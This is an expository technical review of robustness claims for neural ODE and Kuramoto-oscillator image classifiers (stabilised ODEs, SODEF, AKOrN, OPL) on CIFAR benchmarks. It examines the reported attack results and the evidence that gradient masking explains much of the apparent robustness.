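A block in a residual network adds a correction f(z) to its input z. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) treats f as a rate of change, dz/dt = f(z), and a numerical solver follows z from time 0 to time T. The simplest solver reproduces the residual block when it takes a single step of length 1.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed a neural ODE to be stable. They split the state into two parts, x and z, which follow

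dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx) and dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz).

Here σ is an increasing activation function and γ is a small damping term. Without σ and γ, these equations only rotate the combined state, which preserves its length whatever W is. The team proves that a sufficiently small change to the input has a small effect at all later times. The proof doesn't establish whether 8/255 is small enough, and it requires γ to be positive, but the team set γ to zero in most of its experiments.

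The first results looked strong. The team replaced the first layer of a small ResNet with this block and trained the network on clean CIFAR-10 images. It reached 91.57% accuracy on clean images and 62.35% under 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031. The same ResNet without the block, adversarially trained with TRADES, reached 76.29% and 45.24%.

The same team then found that the robustness came from the solver. An adaptive solver estimates its error and adjusts the length of its steps accordingly, while a fixed-step solver keeps the length constant. The next table gives accuracies in per cent for larger networks, each trained with the solver shown.

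| Type of network | Solver | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised first layer | Fixed steps | 94.41 | 0 |
| Stabilised first layer | Adaptive steps | 94.22 | 71.20 |
| Ordinary neural ODE | Fixed steps | 87.04 | 0 |
| Ordinary neural ODE | Adaptive steps | 87.41 | 42.69 |

With fixed steps, the stable design gave no robustness. With adaptive steps, even a neural ODE without the stable design appeared fairly robust. Huang, Yu and colleagues conclude that the changing step lengths disturb the gradient enough to weaken PGD. Results from two other attacks support this. An attack on the gap between class scores, instead of the cross-entropy loss, cut the accuracy of the network that had scored 62.35% to 0%, and a gradient-free attack cut it to 11.68%. The TRADES network's accuracy under these attacks was 39.77% and 65.97%, respectively.

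*Improving Neural ODEs via Knowledge Distillation* (2022) disputes this explanation and attributes the robustness of neural ODEs to how long the state evolves. But letting the state evolve for longer can also shrink the gradient, as in the one-variable example, so higher accuracy under PGD at longer times fits both explanations.

### Stable resting states for image features

In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) tried to place each image's features near a stable resting state. Their network, SODEF, puts a neural ODE between an ordinary feature extractor and the final layer. Soft penalties in the training loss discourage movement at the starting point and encourage dynamics that pull nearby states back. A fixed final layer keeps the directions for different classes as far apart as possible.

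They also prove that the ideal is unattainable if the features fill a continuous region. The features can't all be stable resting states, because a stable state attracts its neighbours, which therefore can't stay where they are. The training instead aims to bring features close to a limited number of resting states, and some images may still lie near an edge.

On CIFAR-100, Kang and colleagues reported 79.10% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, without adversarial training. The result depended heavily on the evolution time T. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack and two of its component attacks.

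| T | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.05 | 87.05 | 4.87 |
| 6 | 23.67 | 87.20 | 4.33 |
| 7 | 69.67 | 86.90 | 30.66 |
| 8 | 85.33 | 86.33 | 78.80 |
| 10 | 86.88 | 86.75 | 79.10 |

Between T = 6 and T = 8, the gradient attack almost completely stops working, as expected if the gradient had become too small to follow. Real robustness could also have improved, and the Square Attack results don't show which explanation is right. At T = 6, Square Attack alone found almost no adversarial examples, even though AutoAttack found them for more than four fifths of the images. Square Attack's failure at T = 10 is therefore very weak evidence of robustness.

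Other tests point to gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, a SODEF network kept 55.59% accuracy under a direct PGD attack but only 34% on adversarial examples made for an ordinary ResNet-18. Kang and colleagues themselves suggest masking as a possible reason.

Kang's team also added SODEF to a network already trained with TRADES, and reported that its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.69% to 57.76%. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) identified a flaw in the transfer test behind this figure. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so most of the images that Kang's team transferred from the TRADES network were clean. When Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead transferred the strongest perturbations they could find, accuracy fell to 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the TRADES network alone. They didn't test the versions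 of SODEF without adversarial training.

### Networks of oscillators

Oscillator networks also evolve over time. Their units rotate and influence one another's rotation. *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (2022) describes an earlier design that defends by masking the gradients attackers use. Later designs aim to make the network itself robust.

The physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto's model describes how oscillators fall into step. Each oscillator i has an angle θᵢ, which changes at the rate

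dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ),

where ωᵢ is its natural speed and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the pull from oscillator j. If two oscillators have the same natural speed and pull on each other with strength 1, a gap of 60° between them shrinks to about 9° after one unit of time. A gap of exactly 180° doesn't shrink, and on either side of it the oscillators close the gap in opposite directions. Synchronisation therefore has the same weakness as other forms of settling.

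Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, built image classifiers from such units, which they call AKOrN. Each oscillator is a list of N numbers with a total length of 1, so with N = 2 it is a point on a circle. A block of the network works as follows:

1. A simple layer turns the image into a set of driving vectors, one for each oscillator. These stay fixed while the oscillators move, so each one pulls its oscillator in a constant direction.
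2. At each step, the block adds the driving vector to the weighted pulls of nearby oscillators. It removes the part of the sum that points along the oscillator itself, adds the oscillator's own rotation, moves the oscillator a short way and rescales it to length 1.
3. After a few steps, the block forms weighted sums of the oscillators and measures their lengths. Two oscillators that point the same way have a sum of length 2, and two that point in opposite ways have a sum of length 0, so the lengths show which oscillators agree.
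4. These lengths provide the driving vectors for the next block. After the last block, the network averages them over the image and computes the class probabilities.

Each oscillator has a fixed length, but this doesn't limit how far a small change to the image can spread, because the pulls and the weighted sums can have any strength. Miyato and colleagues prove that the oscillators always move towards lower energy if the connections meet certain conditions, including symmetry. This stability theorem doesn't cover the trained networks, which lack the symmetry because networks without it performed better. The convolutional classifier also takes only three steps per block, so its state may not have settled by the end of each block.

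The networks were trained on clean images, with some pretraining on a larger dataset. They were then attacked using AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255, and the gradients were averaged over the networks' random starting states.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar network without oscillators | 93.46 | 0.00 |
| AKOrN, convolutional, N = 2 | 88.91 | 58.91 |
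| AKOrN with attention, N = 2 | 91.23 | 51.56 |
| AKOrN with attention, N = 4 | 93.51 | 0.00 |

Going from two dimensions to four removes all the measured robustness. In another version with N = 2, leaving out the projection in the second step also removes it, lowering robust accuracy from 64.9% to 0.1% and raising clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.9%. Either change could make the network truly fragile or make the gradients easier for an attack to follow.

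Miyato and colleagues observed that the oscillators fluctuate noisily when N = 2. To check whether resistance to noise explains the result, they trained ordinary ResNets on noisy images. The best reached 25.5% robust accuracy, so this doesn't account for the whole score. The comparison can't rule out masking, however. They say that understanding why N = 2 helps will take further experiments and mathematical analysis. They don't report how many random starts they averaged over.

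### Oscillatory predictive learning

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) add a new form of pretraining to AKOrN and call the result oscillatory predictive learning (OPL). The network has three convolutional blocks of three steps each, with 64 two-dimensional oscillators at every image position.

Pretraining uses a method called X-PhiNet, which needs no labels. It makes two altered versions of each image and passes both through the network. A small predictor then learns to turn the features of one version into those of the other. The first part of the loss is the negative cosine similarity between the prediction and the target, so it is lowest when the two point the same way. The second part trains another predictor to match the features of the unaltered image, using squared error. Those features come from a slow copy of the network, whose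 weights follow

slow weights ← 0.99 × slow weights + 0.01 × current weights.

After 400 epochs, the team keeps the slow copy, adds a classification layer, and trains it for another 400 epochs on labelled clean images with ordinary cross-entropy. OPL does not train on attacked images or use a purification step to clean up images before classification. Training took about 1/358 of the computation that Habibi and colleagues list for the RobustBench leader.

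The attack in the next table is the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean (%) | Randomised AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 with X-PhiNet pretraining | 82.04 | 0.17 |
| AKOrN | 84.99 | 64.98 |
| OPL | 86.81 | 76.63 |

The 76.63% score is an average over five trained networks, with a standard deviation of 0.76. On CIFAR-100, OPL scored 50.44%, compared with 42.7% for the best adversarially trained network, but the team doesn't report clean accuracy for that dataset. If the CIFAR-10 score held up, OPL would exceed the 74% target for robust accuracy but miss the 94% target for clean accuracy by about seven points.

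The oscillators appear to supply most of the robustness, since pretraining doesn't make a ResNet-50 more robust. But the results don't fit the idea that settling absorbs the perturbation. Increasing the steps per block from three to five gave the state more time to settle, yet clean accuracy fell to 65.36% and robust accuracy to 54.05%.

### How strong were the attacks on OPL?

The randomised version of AutoAttack runs only two of the suite's attack types, both forms of Auto-PGD. Habibi and colleagues averaged each gradient over 20 random starting states. They also ran two attacks that don't use the network's gradient, and PGD with up to 100 steps and five restarts, averaging over five starting states. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

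| Attack on OPL | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 81.81 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10 |
| Randomised AutoAttack | 76.63 |
| PGD examples made for an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59 |

The last row is the most important because the examples made for a ResNet-50 used no information about OPL's weights, yet they fooled OPL more often than any attack with full access. This is a standard warning sign of masked gradients, and *Fluently Lying* (2026) calls it the primary one. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the robust accuracy further.

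OPL's robust accuracy is therefore at most about 70.6%, below that of the RobustBench leader. PGD fooled the network on 10.7% of the test images, and the transferred examples fooled it on 16.2%. The team doesn't report how much these two sets of images overlap. If they don't overlap at all, OPL's robust accuracy is at most 59.9%.

The transferred examples also cast doubt on the benefit of pretraining. OPL beats plain AKOrN by 11.65 points under AutoAttack, but by only 3.5 points on the transferred examples (70.59% to 67.05%). Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from gradients that are harder to follow. Plain AKOrN doesn't show the same warning sign, because its accuracy is lower under AutoAttack (64.98%) than on the transferred examples.

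Habibi and colleagues argue against masking on the grounds that accuracy falls as PGD takes more steps and that Square Attack does worse than AutoAttack. The first result shows that the gradients carry some information, but they may still not lead to the worst perturbation. The second is weak evidence, as the SODEF results show. Random starting states make Square Attack's task even harder, because the scores it uses to check whether each trial change helped vary by chance.

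Randomness is probably not the main cause of any masking. A version of OPL with fixed starting states had 76.81% robust accuracy and 85.25% clean accuracy. Since this version isn't random, the team could have tested it with all four standard attacks, but the paper reports no such test. If the gradients are misleading, the oscillators' evolution is the more likely cause. The paper doesn't say explicitly whether the attacks computed gradients through all nine steps of that evolution. Standard software would do so by default, and the released code should make this easy to check.

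No attack used a simplified copy of the defence. An ordinary ResNet-50 is a poor substitute because it has no oscillators. OPL with N = 4 is a much closer one, with the same layout and pretraining. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 0.03%, so its gradients are clearly useful to an attacker. Examples made for that network might transfer to the N = 2 version much better than those from a ResNet. The evaluation also varied the number of attack steps but not the perturbation budget, so it included no reported unlimited-budget check.

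Two runs in the team's list of experiments have identical settings and similar clean accuracy, 87.91% and 89.61%, but their robust accuracies are 75.85% and 30.13%. Either the list omits a setting that affects robustness, or robustness varies far more between runs than the standard deviation of 0.76 suggests.

The self-ensemble isn't the only randomised defence to do well under AutoAttack and then fail under an adaptive attack. Boytsov (2025) built a randomised ensemble to expose weaknesses in AutoAttack, and it scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under the full suite but 18.2% under an adaptive attack. OPL differs from both in design, so these results don't predict its true robust accuracy, but they show that a high AutoAttack score is weak evidence of robustness for a network of this kind. No independent re-evaluation of OPL seems to have appeared.
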